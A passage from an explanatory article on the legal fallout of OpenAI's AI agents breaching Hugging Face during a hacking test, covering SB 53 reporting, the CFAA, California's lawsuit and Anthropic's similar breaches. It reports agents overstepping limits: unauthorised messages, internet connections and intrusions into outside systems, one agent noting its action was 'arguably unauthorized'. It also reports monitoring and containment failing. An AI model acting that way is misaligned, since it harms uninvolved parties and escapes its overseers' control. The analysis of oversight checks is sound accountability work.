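OpenAI could also rely on the exception for tests, since the attack happened during one. But that test was designed to measure whether agents could exploit the software they had been given, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. The first unauthorised messages and internet connections occurred during training, which makes the exception harder to apply to them.

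OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". Those statements would make it awkward for the company to argue that catastrophic risk had not materially increased. The fourth clause probably applied, but a company's lawyers could advise otherwise in good faith.

If the clause applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August. Such reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one. The public learned of OpenAI's role two weeks before that deadline because the company chose to announce it, and perhaps also because Hugging Face had already published its own account of the incident.

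OpenAI has called for a stronger SB 53. The simplest change would be to remove the injury requirement from the third kind of incident, but that alone might flood the state with reports of minor errors, such as an agent deleting the wrong file. A narrower rule could require a report whenever a developer's model enters an outsider's computer without permission, even if no one is hurt. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face case.

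### Who is responsible when an agent enters a computer?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, prohibits unauthorised access to protected computers. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, became the first federal appeals court to consider how the Act applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

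The case concerned Perplexity's browser, which has an AI assistant that can buy things for its user. Amazon told Perplexity that the assistant was not welcome in its online store, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon block them. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to win. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that, when a user gives the agent a task on Amazon's site, it is "the user who ‘accessed’ Amazon's computers", not Perplexity. The ruling also covers California's computer fraud law. It concerned only a preliminary injunction, so it doesn't finally decide who was liable.

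If the person who gives an agent its task is the one who enters the computer, that person was OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, because it built the agents, set them the task and ran them on its own computers. This reading helps developers when a customer sets the task, since it makes the customer responsible for the agent's visit, but OpenAI had no customer here.

The comparison is imperfect because, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes, Perplexity's assistant can't operate without a user's direction. A shopper who sends the assistant to Amazon intends it to go there, but nobody at OpenAI told an agent to enter Hugging Face. The CFAA generally punishes intentional access, so OpenAI could argue that it intended only a contained test.

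During the attack, one agent described it in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized." Courts often attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer. No appeals court appears to have extended that principle to software, and judges may hesitate to do so because an agent's written reasoning is not a reliable record of intent in the human sense.

The hacking laws might therefore not cover an intrusion that no person intended. Negligence law covers many such cases because it doesn't require intent, so Hugging Face could try to recover the cost of its investigation and repairs through a negligence claim. So far it has publicly chosen to cooperate with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for working with it, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models for security work.

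### September to November: subpoena, class action and lawsuit

In September, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced a formal investigation of the attack, and at the end of the month he subpoenaed OpenAI. By then OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models. Headwaters Wire, citing the complaint, reports that OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September and ended it on 1 October.

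A related class action followed, in which a few people sue on behalf of many with the same complaint. Private claimants under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, and most other claims require some concrete injury. Someone whose private data became public has a better chance than someone who only fears the next attack. An attorney general doesn't have to show such a loss or injury, which is one reason the state's case matters more to third parties who have not yet suffered a loss.

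The Federal Trade Commission separately demanded documents in October. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on two grounds.

**Unfair competition.** California's law prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, when its containment and monitoring were both inadequate. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring described in its *Preparedness Framework*.

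**Public nuisance.** A public nuisance is a condition that endangers or interferes with a whole community. The law developed to address hazards such as polluted water, and California cities and counties later used it against makers of lead paint. The state argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anything connected to the internet. This claim suits bystanders because it concerns a danger to everyone and doesn't depend on a contract or a purchase. It is also less predictable, because a court has to decide whether software tests are comparable to hazards such as polluted water.

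The state is seeking an injunction that would change how OpenAI works, an order to end the nuisance, the surrender of profits from the alleged practices, and civil penalties. Headwaters Wire reports penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation.

| If one violation is | Violations | Penalty for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each alleged loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
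| Each alleged hostile action against Hugging Face | 17,600 | $88 million |

The first figure is trivial for OpenAI. Surrendering profits might not cost it much either, because it never sold the experimental model behind most of the attack. The injunction is the remedy most likely to protect outsiders, since a judge could require monitoring of every test and punish OpenAI for disobeying.

#### More than 80 alleged losses of control

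The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI "recently admitted" to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state describes other attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that held health information.

The complaint's opening doesn't define a loss of control, so the 80 could include anything from a serious intrusion to an agent briefly visiting a forbidden website. OpenAI's July statement that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack could still be true. Even so, 80 is far more than most people would have guessed from the "small number of cases" OpenAI mentioned that month.

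Bonta also accuses OpenAI of refusing to hand over records. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state received "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Bonta says the company also failed to give detailed information on dozens of other incidents, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026).

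OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had "engaged constructively" with Bonta's office and made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. He pointed to the published reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. He said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

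OpenAI evidently gave the state some information, since the count of 80 came from the company. But a count is of little use to an investigator who can't see what happened in each case. OpenAI may have good reasons to redact details that would help an attacker, but a court can protect sensitive records and still let the state see them. The judge can now order OpenAI to produce the records.

OpenAI has a sound reason for weakening a model's safeguards in a hacking test, but a weaker excuse for leaving the test unmonitored, since monitoring it doesn't distort the result.

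### Anthropic's three breaches

Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had breached three companies during security tests, which supports Pusateri's point that the problem isn't unique to OpenAI. Johnson also reports METR's testimony to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them.

It is only a partial defence, since a whole industry can be careless. California's case also rests on facts specific to OpenAI: the length and scale of the attack, the signs its staff saw in May, what it told the public and how it answered the subpoenas. The number of victims is a poor way to compare the two developers. One long intrusion into a platform that many other companies use may be worse than three brief ones, and a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't.

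In both cases, none of the companies whose systems the models entered had agreed to take part in a test, and the public learned of the developers' roles largely through the developers' own announcements. The federal government has at least asked both developers for records, but California has sued only OpenAI.

### Which checks worked, and when

| Check | When it worked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
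| Staff warnings | Not at all | A team saw the signs in late May, but the tests continued. |
| OpenAI's monitoring | After | The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July. |
| Release procedure | Not at all | OpenAI had no plan to release the main model involved. |
| SSC | After | It oversaw the review. |
| External evaluators | After | METR and Redwood reported on 26 August. |
| External auditors | Not at all | The White House accord that calls for them dates from 29 September. |
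| SB 53 incident reporting | Not at all, as far as the public can see | The definition may not cover the attack, and any report is confidential. |
| Terms of service | Not at all | They govern customers' use of OpenAI's products, not its experiments. |
| Regulators and attorneys general | After | Their demands for records began in September. |
| Courts | Not yet | California's case is at an early stage. |

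A check that detects an attack only afterwards can still help prevent the next one. OpenAI estimates that if its newer monitoring system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT made a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same hacking test. OpenAI therefore already had some of the protection Hugging Face needed, but used it for its customers and not for its experiments.

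Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim. Its security team could detect the intrusion, stop it and use its own AI models to reconstruct what the agents had done. The owner of a small website might never notice a similar intrusion, and would have to depend on OpenAI to find it in OpenAI's records and contact them.
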